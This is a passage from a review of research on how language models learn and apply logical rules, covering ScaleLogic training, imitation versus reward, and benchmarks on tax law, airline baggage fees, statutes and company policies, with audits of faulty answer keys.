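Each problem has a list of facts and rules and four candidate conclusions. The program builds a complete proof for each candidate, then breaks three of the proofs by removing one fact or rule, or by adding or removing a "not". Every wrong candidate therefore has almost everything a proof needs, like Ben's charge when his status is missing. The properties are random five-letter strings, so knowledge about the world can't help. The researchers checked 1,000 problems from each configuration with a solver, and all the labels were correct.

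They trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model with its built-in reasoning mode switched off, and counted the training steps it needed to reach 90 percent accuracy on new problems. Each step used 256 problems with eight answers apiece. The number of steps T grew with proof depth D as

T = a × Dᵞ

where a is a constant and the exponent γ depends on the logic. Each row of the table adds one logical word to those above it.

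| Logic | Example of a new rule | γ | Cost of doubling the depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| If-then | If Alice is a cat, then Alice is a mammal | 1.05 | 2.1 times |
| And | If Alice has fur and is a vertebrate, then Alice is a mammal | 1.67 | 3.2 times |
| Not | If Alice is a mammal, then Alice is not a bird | 1.77 | 3.4 times |
| Or | If Alice is a pet, then Alice is a cat or a dog | 2.11 | 4.3 times |
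| For all | Anyone who is a cat is a mammal | 2.60 | 6.1 times |

With if-then rules alone, each extra step of depth takes about the same amount of additional training. With "and", the model must establish several conditions before it can go on, and with "or", it must deal with each possibility. The baggage rule combines "and" with "not", so it belongs in the third row, unless the tariff states it for all passengers at once.

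Longer problems and more complicated sentences don't explain the pattern. When Wang and colleagues padded simple if-then rules with empty phrases such as "and True" and "or False", the exponent stayed close to 1. A model with 8 billion parameters gave almost the same exponents, from 0.99 to 2.53.

This result is more hopeful than T5's collapse on the Hitachi axioms, where training on deeper proofs barely helped. Here the training required grew only as a power of proof depth, even though the number of possible proofs may grow exponentially. But the problems are easier in some ways, since they never require a proof by contradiction and have at most five added distractor rules. Problems in the richest logic went no deeper than 14, and most settings had a single training run, so the formula may not hold at much greater depths.

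The order of training also made a difference. With "and" rules, γ was 1.70 when the model saw all depths from the start, 1.33 when the depth increased gradually, and 2.36 when the model trained only on the deepest problems.

### Gains on mathematics and science

Wang and colleagues then tested the trained models on six sets of mathematics problems and two sets of science questions. They prompted the models to reason step by step both before and after training, so any improvement was in addition to the prompt's effect.

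The average score rose from 49.4 to 60.1 percent after training on the richest logic at depth 14. Training on if-then rules alone never raised it above 52.0 percent, even at depth 96. The largest improvement was on the 2024 AIME, from 21.7 to 43.8 percent, though that competition has only 30 problems. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, the score rose from 42.6 to 48.2 percent, but the share of questions the model got right at least once in eight attempts fell from 76.3 to 72.2 percent. The training made the model more reliable on this set without widening the range of questions it could answer.

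One example shows the kind of reasoning that may have carried over. The problem asks how many whole numbers k between −500 and 500 give the equation log(kx) = 2 log(x + 2) exactly one real solution. The original model counted only values for which a quadratic has a single root, and answered 2. The trained model also included values for which the quadratic has two roots but only one is allowed, and gave the correct answer, 501. It was right in seven of eight attempts, while the original never was. Wang and colleagues picked the example, so it may not be typical, but looking for a second case is similar to looking for an exception on another page of a tariff.

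### Three times the training depth

A model trained to a given depth could also solve somewhat deeper problems. The models trained to depths 12 and 14 got steadily worse beyond that, and did no better than chance at around three times their training depth. Training on deeper problems raised this limit but didn't remove it.

Larger models not trained on ScaleLogic also struggled. Wang and colleagues gave six of them 30 problems at each depth in the richest logic. GPT-4o was near chance by depth 8 and DeepSeek-V3.1 by depth 20. The other four, reasoning models that included GPT-5.4-mini and DeepSeek-R1, did better on deeper problems, but all four declined markedly beyond depth 12. At depth 28, only one of the six, a 397-billion-parameter version of Alibaba's Qwen3.5, matched the 40 percent scored by the 4-billion-parameter model trained on ScaleLogic.

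That comparison is less impressive than it sounds. Guessing would score 25 percent on average, or seven or eight of the 30 problems, and a score of 40 percent is 12. The small model had also been trained on this exact kind of problem. The six models don't include the leading ones of late 2026, which may reach greater depths.

### An audit of the written steps

Rewarding a model for its final answer does not directly train it to write valid steps, so Wang and colleagues checked the reasoning of a model they had trained on the richest logic at depth 8. They took 2,000 answers to 500 new problems and kept the 1,768 that were correct. A program extracted every plain statement, such as "Alice is not a bird", and a prover tested whether it followed from the problem's facts and rules. They did the same for a copy of the model trained to imitate correct proofs.

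| | Reinforcement learning | Imitation |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers, out of 2,000 | 1,768 | 1,941 |
| Statements per correct answer | 50.5 | 6.6 |
| Statements that follow from the problem | 94.6% | 98.2% |
| Correct answers supported by earlier statements | 89.4% | 97.7% |

Nine in ten correct answers were supported by the text before them. When GPT-4 answered the shorter Hitachi problems correctly, it gave a correct proof only about a quarter of the time. This audit is more lenient than a check of the proof, because it passes any statement that follows from the problem as a whole, even if the model gave a bad reason for it or none. It is strict in another way, since it can fail a model that reaches the answer by validly ruling out the other three candidates.

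The reinforcement-learning model still made between two and three unfounded statements in an average correct answer. Imitation taught better proofs on the task itself. Of all the imitating model's answers, 95 percent were both correct and supported, compared with 79 percent for the reinforcement-learning model.

### Imitation against reward

The two models came from a matched test in which Wang and colleagues trained copies of Qwen3-4B on the same problems in different ways. They trained the imitation copy with two passes through 100,000 solver-verified proofs, which gave it about as many training examples as the reinforcement-learning run. As further controls, they rewarded one copy only for using the right answer format and another at random.

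| Training | New ScaleLogic problems (%) | Eight benchmarks (%) | Change on the benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34.4 | 49.4 | |
| Imitation, one pass | 89.8 | 25.0 | −24.4 |
| Imitation, two passes | 97.3 | 24.1 | −25.3 |
| Reward for format only | 37.4 | 49.4 | 0.0 |
| Random reward | 32.2 | 48.1 | −1.3 |
| Reward for correct answers | 90.3 | 55.7 | +6.3 |

Training by imitation gave the best results on the training task but greatly reduced performance on other tasks. In the controls, reinforcement learning helped only when the reward depended on correct answers.

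Part of the damage probably comes from changes in how the model writes its answers rather than from lost reasoning ability. After two passes, the imitating model scored 9.2 percent on GPQA-Diamond, where guessing among four options would give 25 percent. On a multiple-choice version of the ZebraLogic logic puzzles, its score fell from 64.7 percent to 4.1 percent. A model that scores so far below chance has probably stopped giving answers in the requested form. The proofs it had learned to imitate were also very short, and a model that applies that style to competition mathematics will leave out most of the work.

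The comparison matched the number of examples but not the computing time. By the end of training, the reinforcement-learning model was writing about 5,600 tokens per answer, so it had far more text to learn from.

The Hitachi group, by contrast, found that imitating proofs improved results almost everywhere. The two experiments differ in several ways that could explain this:

| | Morishita and colleagues | Wang and colleagues |
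|---|---|---|
| Model | Llama-3.1, 8 and 70 billion parameters | Qwen3-4B, which had already had extensive training in reasoning |
| Control of forgetting | Recall Adam | None reported |
| Proofs | 100,000, one pass | 100,000, one or two passes |
| Scoring | 31 benchmarks, mostly with five worked examples in the prompt | Eight benchmarks, no examples, long written reasoning |

Forgetting is most likely the main cause. When the Hitachi group trained the smaller Llama without Recall Adam, its BBH score fell by 30 points when it wrote out its reasoning and was given no examples, but by only 4 when it gave just the answer and was given three examples. Wang and colleagues used the kind of scoring that was most sensitive in that experiment, and their model had more reasoning habits to lose. Worked examples in a prompt can partly hide such a loss because they show the model how to answer.

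The scoring can't be the whole explanation. The Hitachi group also tested its models on the MATH benchmark, where they wrote out their reasoning and were given no examples. Training on FLDx2 raised the larger Llama's score from 65.4 to 73.0 percent and the smaller one's from 39.5 to 48.4 percent. So imitation can improve written reasoning on unfamiliar problems if something preserves the model's existing behavior. The fine-tuned models in Zhou and colleagues' study also improved on logic problems outside their training set.

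The matched test therefore shows that reinforcement learning is much safer than unprotected imitation, but not that it beats imitation with Recall Adam. A fair test of that would need to compare both methods on the same model.

### From fictional families to real questions

Mathematics and logic puzzles differ greatly from a question about a passenger and a tariff, which largely requires finding the relevant facts in a text and connecting them. In *Learning from Synthetic Data Improves Multi-Hop Reasoning*, Kabra, Yin and colleagues (2026) trained models on questions closer to this kind. One of their training sets, PhantomWiki, consists of encyclopedia-style articles about invented people. A typical question is "Who is the nephew of the friend of the person whose hobby is birdwatching?" To answer it, the model has to link facts from several articles.

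The training prompts included 11 worked examples with written reasoning, so this experiment combines few-shot prompting with training. Kabra and colleagues added the examples mainly to fix the format of the answers. The results don't separate the effect of the examples from that of the reward.

The researchers then tested the models on five sets of questions about real or realistic subjects, each with irrelevant paragraphs mixed in. Qwen3-0.6B, a very small model, improved on all five, by 56 to 131 percent of its original score. The fictional articles could not have supplied the answers. Training on generated problems about arithmetic, family trees, or knights and knaves also helped. Rewarding format alone did little for this model, but it accounted for much of the gain in an older Qwen model that had rarely used the right format.

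Kabra and colleagues also compared training by reward with training by imitation, using generated arithmetic problems that come with written solutions. HotpotQA is one of the sets of real questions, and its F1 score gives partial credit for partly correct answers. Both scores are out of 100.

| Model | Test | Before | Imitation | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | Generated arithmetic | 2.4 | 77.4 | 64.5 |
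| Qwen3-0.6B | HotpotQA | 35.7 | 40.0 | 47.9 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | Generated arithmetic | 13.5 | 77.4 | 85.3 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | HotpotQA | 59.4 | 57.6 | 66.6 |

Training with reward transferred better than imitation in both models, which agrees with Wang and colleagues. But imitation did little harm here, and the smaller model may have gained slightly. Imitating generated solutions therefore does not always cause a loss like the 25-point one on ScaleLogic.

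Training on real questions of the same kind still worked better than training on fictional ones. Following a chain of relatives is also simpler than applying a tariff, because each link is a stated fact and no rule has an exception that could cancel the answer.

### Why the training set needs easy problems

Reinforcement learning can only strengthen correct answers that the model already produces now and then. *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* (Ran-Milo, Alexander and colleagues, 2026) works out what this means for the choice of training problems. In its mathematical model, a very simple transformer receives two separate chains of points in scrambled order, along with a starting point on one of them, and has to name the end of that chain. It may write down other points first, and gets a reward only if it names the right end.

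They proved that the model learns to follow the chain link by link if a fixed share of the training problems start close to the end. The time it needs grows roughly as the square of the chain's length. Once trained, it takes the correct next step with high probability from any starting point, including ones it never trained on. If every training problem starts far from the end, the model stays almost unchanged for a time that grows exponentially with the chain's length.

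A rough calculation shows why. Suppose a model takes each step correctly 90 percent of the time, and that after any mistake its answer has a 50 percent chance of being right. With two steps left, it will be right 90.5 percent of the time. Improving its accuracy per step to 91 percent raises that figure by 0.9 percentage points, which soon becomes detectable in the rewards. With 100 steps left, the model is right almost exactly half the time, and the same improvement adds only about 0.003 percentage points, so the reward provides practically no information about whether the steps got better.

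Ran-Milo and colleagues checked the prediction on a real language model, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, using systems of equations in which some variables depend on others. They tested it on problems of difficulty 15:

| Difficulty of the training problems | Accuracy at difficulty 15 (%) |
|---|---|
| 15 only | 52.9 |
| 1 to 15 | 96.2 |
| 1 to 10 | 91.6 |

Training on easier problems worked far better than training only on problems like those in the test, even when the model had never seen any as hard as the test problems. Training only on very simple problems also failed.

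The ScaleLogic results point the same way, since training on the deepest problems alone needed the most training. It was slow but not hopeless, probably because the model started with some ability and the proofs were short enough for it to succeed occasionally. The theory is too optimistic in predicting that a model can go on to chains of any length, since the models trained on ScaleLogic were guessing on problems three times as deep as those they had trained on. The theory gives each point only one link forward, so it leaves out the choice between several applicable rules that a model faces in a long tariff.

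## Prompted models on tax law, statutes and company rules

In a generated puzzle, every rule is a short sentence and every word has one fixed meaning. Legislatures and airlines, however, write rules for people, who have to find the relevant ones, decide what the words cover and notice when two rules conflict.

### Five parts of one decision

Suppose Ben also checks a 9 kg boot bag with a helmet in it, and the airline's tariff has four more rules:

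| Rule | Text |
|---|---|
| 6 | A second checked item costs $40. |
| 7 | A boot bag travels free with a pair of skis. |
| 8 | Where two rules conflict, the one about sports equipment applies. |
| 9 | All fees carry a tax of 8 percent. |

Rules 6 and 7 disagree about the boot bag, and rule 8 decides in favor of rule 7. Ben therefore owes $100 for the skis, nothing for the bag and $8 in tax, which makes $108. Getting there takes five kinds of work, and a model can fail at each:

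| Part | In Ben's case | A possible mistake | Charge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find the rules | Rule 7 is on the page about winter sports | Reads only the general fees | $151.20 |
| Match the facts to the terms | A boot bag with a helmet in it is still a boot bag | Treats it as an ordinary bag | $151.20 |
| Check the exceptions | Ben has no gold status, so the $100 fee stands | Waives the fee anyway | $0 |
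| Combine the results | Rule 8 puts rule 7 ahead of rule 6 | Lets rule 6 win because it comes first | $151.20 |
| Calculate | 8 percent of $100 is $8 | Adds 80 cents | $100.80 |

Three of these mistakes produce the same charge, so a wrong total doesn't show which part failed.

### GPT-3 and the tax code

The usual test of these skills in tax law is SARA, the Statutory Reasoning Assessment, which Holzenberger, Blair-Stanek and Van Durme published in 2020. It has nine sections of the US tax code and 376 invented cases. In 276 cases the model must decide whether a statement follows from the law and the facts, and in the other 100 it must calculate how much tax someone owes. *Language Models and Logic Programs for Trustworthy Tax Reasoning* (2025) notes that SARA differs from a mathematics test because arithmetic has a few universal rules that a model learns in training, while the supplied document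 sets the rules in SARA.

SARA's makers edited the statutes to remove ambiguity, but real disputes often depend on what a word covers. In Nix v. Hedden, for example, the US Supreme Court had to decide whether tomatoes were vegetables under a customs law.

The first systems trained on SARA did poorly, because it has few examples for such a complex task. *Factoring Statutory Reasoning as Language Understanding Challenges* (2021) responded by dividing the work into a sequence of four smaller tasks. Large language models then made it possible to skip the training. Blair-Stanek, Holzenberger and Van Durme (2023), in *Can GPT-3 Perform Statutory Reasoning?*, gave GPT-3 the 100 yes-or-no questions in SARA's test set. These are the percentages it answered correctly:

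| Prompt | With the statute | Without the statute |
|---|---|---|
| No examples, direct | 71 | 38 |
| No examples, "Let's think step by step" | 65 | 49 |
| Four similar cases, direct | 48 | 53 |
| Four similar cases, "Let's think step by step" | 60 | 48 |
| Ten cases with written reasoning | 57 | 57 |

GPT-3 did best with the plainest prompt, which had the statute but no examples and no request to reason. It got 71 of the 100 cases right, while guessing would score 50 percent and the best earlier system scored 59. Adding "Let's think step by step" lowered the score to 65, but each score has a margin of about 8 points either way, so the drop could be chance. With that sentence, GPT-3 got slightly more of the 28 cases without numbers right (21 instead of 18) and fewer of the 72 with numbers (44 instead of 53). When the prompt included ten worked cases, GPT-3 scored the same with or without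 the statute, so it probably made little use of the text.

Some mistakes came from matching facts to the wrong terms. In one case, GPT-3 correctly worked out that Alice was Bob's stepmother, but then applied the paragraph on fathers, mothers and their ancestors instead of the next one, which covers stepmothers.

GPT-3 had also learned parts of the tax code in training. Given the text of SARA's nine sections, it could name the right section number for eight. Blair-Stanek and colleagues could not tell how much this knowledge affected its answers, so they wrote a program that generates statutes full of invented words. In one of these, a "rolang" is any soultratessly or any parkinse. Subsection (b) defines soultratessly, and (c) defines parkinse. Alexis is a portle, which is a kind of parkinse, so only (c) applies to Alexis. GPT-3 repeated all the definitions correctly and then concluded that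 (b) applied.

The model answered 78 percent of such questions correctly, where guessing would score 50. In about 97 percent of its errors, it applied a subsection that did not apply. The Hitachi group noticed a similar pattern, in which models draw a conclusion even though one of its conditions is missing. Two worked examples raised the score to 100 percent on the simplest statutes, but only from 75 to 81 percent on the largest.

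### Splitting a rule into its elements

Lawyers guard against such slips by dividing a rule into its conditions, which they call elements, and deciding each one separately. Servantez, Barrow and colleagues (2024), in *Chain of Logic*, turned this practice into a prompt. One of their test cases concerns Dustin, who lives in Arizona and repairs computers in Oregon and two other states. On the way to a job in Washington, Dustin has a car crash in Oregon with Laura, who sues him there. Does the Oregon court have jurisdiction over Dustin? The model works through six steps:

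1. Label the rule, the facts and the question.
2. Split the rule into elements. Here they are A (the defendant lives in the state), B (the defendant has sufficient contacts with the state) and C (the claim arises from those contacts).
3. Write down how the elements combine: A or (B and C).
4. Turn each element into a question and answer it with a reason.
5. Put the answers into the expression: false or (true and true).
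6. Work out the result, which is true.

GPT-3.5 answered that there was no jurisdiction when prompted with an ordinary chain of thought, but reached the expected answer with Chain of Logic. Its reason for C was still weak. It wrote that the claim arises from Dustin's contacts with Oregon because the crash happened there, which doesn't connect the crash with the repair work. Chain of Logic makes a doubtful judgement like this easy to find but doesn't improve it.

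The test rules came from *LegalBench* (2023), a collection of legal reasoning tasks. Each prompt had one worked example about a rule other than the one being tested, so the model had to find the elements itself. The table shows the average percentage of correct answers in February 2024.

| Model | Direct, no example | Chain of thought, one example | Chain of Logic, one example |
|---|---|---|---|
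| GPT-3.5 | 76.3 | 70.1 | 87.0 |
| GPT-4 | 90.4 | 89.1 | 92.3 |
| Llama 2 70B | 74.2 | 71.8 | 74.6 |
| Mistral 7B | 60.8 | 46.4 | 63.1 |

Chain of Logic beat an ordinary chain of thought by about 10 points on average. Asking directly also beat chain of thought, by 6 points, so Chain of Logic's gain over asking directly was about 4 points. Most of that 4-point gain came from GPT-3.5.

The method helped GPT-3.5 most when it had to add up several claims and compare the total with a $75,000 threshold. On one such task, it scored 36 points higher with the method than with a direct question. On the hardest task, with two plaintiffs and two defendants, it still got only 61.7 percent right.

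In Chain of Logic, the prompt supplies the one relevant rule, so the model doesn't have to find it and only has to decide whether it applies. Servantez and colleagues note that working out a tax bill takes more reasoning after that decision.

### Fees, trades and tax returns

In early 2024 a Canadian airline had to compensate a customer whom its chatbot had misinformed. *RuleArena* (Zhou, Hua and colleagues, 2024) cites this case as a reason to test models on real rules in full. It uses 10 baggage rules from American Airlines, 31 income tax rules from the US Internal Revenue Service, and 54 rules on player transactions from the agreements that govern the National Basketball Association (NBA). A model gets all the rules for one area, up to 20,000 tokens, and a case to decide.

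The 816 cases are divided into three levels of difficulty. Harder airline cases have more bags, and harder tax cases need more forms. For airline and tax cases, the researchers wrote programs that calculate the right amount. People who know the NBA's rules wrote the basketball cases. In these, the model must either approve a set of transactions or name the team and the transaction that break a rule.

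All the prompts asked for a chain of thought. The table shows the percentage of correct final answers when the prompt included no worked example, as published in December 2024.

| Rules | Model | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | GPT-4o | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Airline | o1-preview | 54 | 37 | 21 |
| Basketball | GPT-4o | 40 | 26 | 24 |
| Basketball | o1-preview | 44 | 47 | 24 |
| Tax | GPT-4o | 42 | 7 | 0 |
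| Tax | o1-preview | 72 | 28 | 19 |

For airline fees, a worked example of an easy case raised GPT-4o's score from 2 to 32 percent on easy cases and o1-preview's from 21 to 46 percent on hard ones. It slightly lowered both models' scores on hard basketball cases.

Zhou and colleagues also scored how well models used and applied individual rules. On hard airline cases with a worked example, GPT-4o used 80 percent of the rules it needed and correctly applied 84 percent of the rules it used. It got only 5 percent of the totals right, since one mistake is enough to make a total wrong.

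The errors fall into three groups:

- **Overlooked rules.** Models rarely forgot the basic fee for a bag, but they often missed rules that apply only under certain conditions. One bag was both too heavy, which costs $200, and too large, which costs $30. A model charged $230, although the airline takes only the higher of the two fees.
- **Confusion between similar rules.** This was mainly a problem in basketball, where several salary exceptions differ only in which teams may use them. A model gave a team below the salary cap an exception meant for teams above it.
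- **Wrong calculations.** A model multiplied $146,144 by 0.24 and got $35,094.56, which is $20 too much.

Of the three measures, the share of needed rules that a model used tracked its final accuracy most closely. Adding irrelevant rules made results worse. Rewriting the airline's and tax office's tables as if-then sentences led models to use more of the right rules but barely changed the number of correct answers.

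### Writing the policy as a program

Models did considerably better on RuleArena when they could write Python code and have a computer run it. *Policy-as-Logic for Robust Reasoning over Rules* (Nair, Lipka and Daly, August 2026) goes further by taking the rules out of the prompt. Claude Opus 4.7 translates each policy into a logic program once. For each new case, another model fills in a list of facts from the question, such as the weight of each bag, without seeing the policy. A solver then works out the decision.

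They compared this with putting the whole policy in the prompt, using the RuleArena cases and a set of workplace situations to classify as safe or unsafe. These are the percentages of correct answers for the largest and smallest of their four models, without worked examples:

| Rules | GPT-OSS-120B, policy in prompt | GPT-OSS-120B, policy as program | Granite-4.1 8B, policy in prompt | Granite-4.1 8B, policy as program |
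|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 38 | 100 | 1 | 61 |
| Tax | 7 | 31 | 0 | 31 |
| Basketball | 25 | 48 | 32 | 36 |
| Workplace conduct | 95 | 96 | 96 | 93 |

The program made no consistent difference to results on the workplace cases. Applying a rule such as "Do not work under the influence of drugs or alcohol" requires no chain of deductions, only a decision about whether the facts fall under its terms, and a language model makes that decision in both methods.

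On tax, all four models scored 31 percent with the program, although they differ greatly in ability. The program they shared probably limited their scores, and Nair and colleagues acknowledge that some of their translations have gaps. The program did make accuracy less sensitive to wording. When the researchers reworded each tax case in six ways, for instance by adding irrelevant details or a frustrated tone, accuracy fell to zero for every model with the policy in the prompt, but stayed between 24 and 29 percent with the program.

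The comparison is a poor guide to step-by-step prompting. With the policy in the prompt, the models' responses to RuleArena cases averaged between 25 and 67 tokens, which is too short to show the work for a tax return, though the count may leave out hidden reasoning. The airline result has another problem. The policy doesn't specify which bags count as the free ones, so the program found more than one permissible answer in 94 of the 300 cases. Nair and colleagues added an instruction to choose the cheapest, but the prompted models used RuleArena's own prompts, which don't contain that instruction.

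### Right answers with missing grounds

RuleArena checks which rules a model used, but a passenger or taxpayer also needs to see why those rules apply. Zhao, Xu and colleagues (September 2026) examined whether models show this in *RGDT-Bench*. They collected 86,784 responses from six open models to questions about policies, contracts, regulations and RuleArena's basketball trades. A language model extracted the claims in each response, and a program compared them with the requirements for a full justification: the right rules, a judgement on every condition, evidence for those judgements, and a correct way of combining them.

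In the paper's opening example, two responses both correctly reject a claim. One gives a missed deadline as the reason, although a valid waiver had removed the deadline. The other mentions the waiver and rejects the claim because the contract doesn't cover it.

On average, 40.2 percent of the correct answers had an incomplete justification. The share ranged from 24.8 percent for Qwen3.5-27B to 76.7 percent for a small Llama model trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs. Most often, the response judged a condition without using the rule that governs it.

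An incomplete answer can still be sound. If Ben had gold status, the rule "gold passengers don't pay the overweight fee" would settle the question about the skis without mentioning their weight. *RGDT-Bench* would fail that answer if its list required a judgement on the weight, so the 40 percent includes some legitimate shortcuts. The labels are also imperfect, since human experts agreed with 87 percent of them.

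Explicitly requiring every condition, rule and piece of evidence in the prompt helped very little. It reduced the share of incomplete justifications by 2.0 percentage points when the model wrote prose and by 1.3 points when it filled in fixed fields. Automatic checking was also of little use. Zhao and colleagues gave 18 existing evaluators the correct answers and had them score how complete the justifications were. The best evaluator scored a complete justification above an incomplete one about 57 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent by chance.

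### When the answer key is wrong

All these scores depend on a correct answer key. In *Follow the Policy, Fail the Benchmark* (November 2026), Xiao and Cai audited nine tests of rule application and found faults in the answers, the scoring programs or the questions.

The program that calculates the answers to RuleArena's tax cases has a fault. On one line of the tax form, taxpayers must subtract one amount from another and enter zero if the result is negative, but the program enters the negative number. In one case, it enters −$1,090 instead of zero and so calculates a refund of $387 for someone who owes $703. This error affects 27 of the 300 answers.

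A second fault is in the scoring program for *LegalBench*'s version of the SARA tax calculations. The program deletes decimal points, so it reads $259,487.13 as $25,948,713 and marks the answer wrong. It also rejects every answer when the correct amount is zero.

Xiao and Cai collected answers from three recent models and scored the same answers before and after fixing these faults. The table shows the percentage marked correct.

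| Model | RuleArena tax, original | RuleArena tax, corrected | SARA amounts, original | SARA amounts, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku 5.5 | 69.7 | 74.7 | 8.3 | 94.8 |
| GPT6 Luna | 80.3 | 87.0 | 9.4 | 90.6 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 65.0 | 73.3 | 8.3 | 91.7 |

The original SARA scores are almost useless as a measure of tax reasoning, because a model that wrote its answers in whole dollars would have scored far better than one that included the cents. Any earlier result from this scoring program is therefore suspect unless the researchers fixed the program first. The corrected scoring is generous, since it counts amounts within about 10 percent of the right one as correct. GPT-3's score of 71 percent is unaffected, because it comes from yes-or-no questions in the original dataset.

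The fault in RuleArena's answer key matters less. It affects 3 of the 100 easy tax cases, 11 of the medium ones and 13 of the hard ones. If the 2024 tests used the same key, correcting it could raise o1-preview's score on hard cases from 19 percent to at most 32 percent, so the low tax scores of that time were mostly due to the models' own mistakes.

The airline scores are harder to correct. In one case, a first-class passenger owes $1,019 or $949 depending on which two bags count as free, and the answer key gives the lower amount. The prompt contains no instruction to find the cheapest arrangement, so a model that answered $1,019 may have applied every stated rule correctly. Adding that instruction would create a new test, and nobody can rescore the old answers against it. The 100 percent that Nair and colleagues reached on airline fees is also less impressive, because their program contained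 the convention used in the answer key.

RuleArena uses a list to detect which rules a model applied, but its basketball list lacks nine rules that some cases require. A perfect response to any of the 46 cases that require them would therefore seem to have missed a rule. This lowers the recall scores for basketball but not the scores for final answers.

Even a program that gives the right answer can contain errors. One reference program in DeonticBench, another set of rule problems, counts a dependent twice and leaves out the taxpayer's own exemption. The two errors cancel out, so the total is correct.

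Xiao and Cai chose the nine tests partly because they could inspect the code. Language models helped with the review, and no tax or legal experts took part. The audit therefore doesn't show how common such faults are, and the answers it left unchanged may also contain errors.

### Scores from 2025 and 2026

Later models do much better on SARA than GPT-3 did. *Reasoners or Translators?* (Kordjamshidi, Aslan and colleagues, May 2026) collects results from 2025 in which DeepSeek-R1 answered 91.8 percent of the yes-or-no questions correctly and GPT-5 got 76 percent of the tax amounts right. In the paper's own tests, Gemini 3 Pro did best on the yes-or-no questions and GPT-5.1 did best on the amounts.

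But SARA has been on the internet since 2020, and newer models may have been trained on it. To check, Kordjamshidi and colleagues showed models an original case among reworded copies and asked which was the original. A model that picks it out more often than chance has probably seen it before. They conclude that prior exposure explains part of the high scores. The models were also less reliable when the researchers changed the numbers in the statutes and cases and recalculated the answers.

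The most recent test separates finding the rules from applying them. Yuan, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *RuleTrek*, built 240 cases in six fields and spread the facts of each over several files, such as salary records and residence logs. The model works as an agent that can search the files and run code for up to 30 minutes. In one version it has to list the relevant rules and how they depend on each other. In another it receives that list and has to decide the case, and in a third it does everything itself. OpenAI's GPT-6.1-Sol had the best average of the 11 models in all three versions in October 2026:

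| Field | Find the rules | Apply supplied rules | Do both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tax | 65.4 | 86.4 | 85.9 |
| Software policy | 67.4 | 68.0 | 59.3 |
| Procurement | 57.8 | 43.1 | 26.9 |
| PostgreSQL (database software) | 47.3 | 25.2 | 25.5 |
| All six fields | 62.5 | 60.4 | 55.3 |

Anthropic's models were not in the comparison, so these may not be the best scores possible at the time.

The size of the rule set doesn't explain the differences between fields. A tax case involves about 12 connected rules and a PostgreSQL case about 14, yet the model scored more than three times as high on tax. Familiarity may be part of the reason, since the US tax code and explanations of it are widely available online.

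On tax law, GPT-6.1-Sol did about as well when it had to find the rules itself as when it was given them. It decided more cases correctly than its score for listing the rules would suggest, so it evidently didn't need to list every rule to get an answer. In procurement, it scored 16 points lower when it had to find the rules itself.

*RuleWeaver* (August 2026) also reports that models have trouble finding the rules. When a case required rules from several sources, Claude Opus 4.6 found 62.5 percent of the rules, more than any other model tested.

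## Combining training and prompting on real rules

Most of the models in those tax, baggage and policy tests had no special training for the task. An airline or a tax office could also train a model on its own rules and cases, and still put the rules in the prompt. Dou, Brena and colleagues (2026), in *DEONTICBENCH*, tried this on real rules. Their 6,232 tasks combine cases from SARA and RuleArena with questions on housing law and a new set of immigration appeals:

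| Rules | Tasks | Hard subset | What the model has to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tax, amounts | 100 | 35 | Calculate the tax someone owes |
| Tax, yes or no | 276 | 30 | Decide whether a claim follows from the law and the facts |
| Baggage | 300 | 80 | Calculate a passenger's total cost |
| Immigration | 242 | 28 | Decide whether an appeal succeeds |
| Housing | 5,314 | 78 | Answer a yes-or-no question about a state's statutes |

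### Answers in words or in Prolog

A model can answer these questions directly or write a program in Prolog, a programming language made of facts and if-then rules. A solver then runs the program. Ben's case might look like this:

```
sports_equipment(skis).
weight(skis, 26).
checked_item(X) :- sports_equipment(X).
fee(X, 100) :- checked_item(X), weight(X, W), W > 23, \+ gold(ben).
```

The sign `:-` means "if", a comma between conditions means "and", and `\+` means "cannot be proved". The solver returns a fee of 100 for the skis. Like RuleTaker, Prolog treats a statement as false if it cannot prove it, so a programmer who wants the answer "unknown" has to write extra rules.

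Dou and colleagues had models answer directly, write a Prolog program, or write one after seeing a few examples. The table shows results on the hard subset for two models from 2025. The first two columns give the percentage of amounts that were correct. The others give macro-F1 scores, which average a model's performance on the two possible answers. Guessing would score about 50 if both answers were equally common.

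| Model | Method | Tax amounts | Baggage | Tax, yes or no | Immigration | Housing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | Direct | 33.5 | 37.8 | 59.5 | 52.6 | 20.8 |
| o3 | Prolog | 44.4 | 18.5 | 32.3 | 48.5 | 39.6 |
| o3 | Prolog with examples | 15.2 | 90.8 | 29.5 | 49.4 | 43.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Direct | 41.2 | 6.2 | 70.0 | 7.2 | 32.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Prolog | 21.9 | 5.7 | 43.9 | 63.0 | 45.0 |
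| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Prolog with examples | 21.6 | 85.8 | 28.7 | 63.1 | 42.9 |

No method was best on every task. On the baggage task, o3 scored 37.8 percent when answering directly and 90.8 percent with Prolog and examples. On yes-or-no tax questions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 70.0 percent when answering directly but 28.7 percent with Prolog and examples.

The improvement on baggage problems came more from the examples than from Prolog, since o3 did worse with Prolog alone than when it answered directly. The examples may have taught the model which bags travel free. The reference program that Dou and colleagues print for a baggage case tries every choice of free bags and takes the cheapest, a convention that RuleArena's policy doesn't state. They did not test direct answers with examples, so the table doesn't show how much of the gain a model could get without Prolog.

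The direct answers probably include written reasoning, since "direct" only means that the model writes no Prolog. Dou and colleagues don't print the prompt they used for these answers, but they mention free-form chains of thought as one way to approach the tasks. One of their Prolog prompts also tells the model to think step by step, so the comparison is mostly between two ways of reasoning to an answer.

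### How the hard cases were chosen

To find hard cases, Dou and colleagues had o3, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 each write two Prolog programs for every task. They considered a task potentially hard if any of its six programs failed. People then removed ambiguous cases, and some of the remaining ones went into the hard subset.

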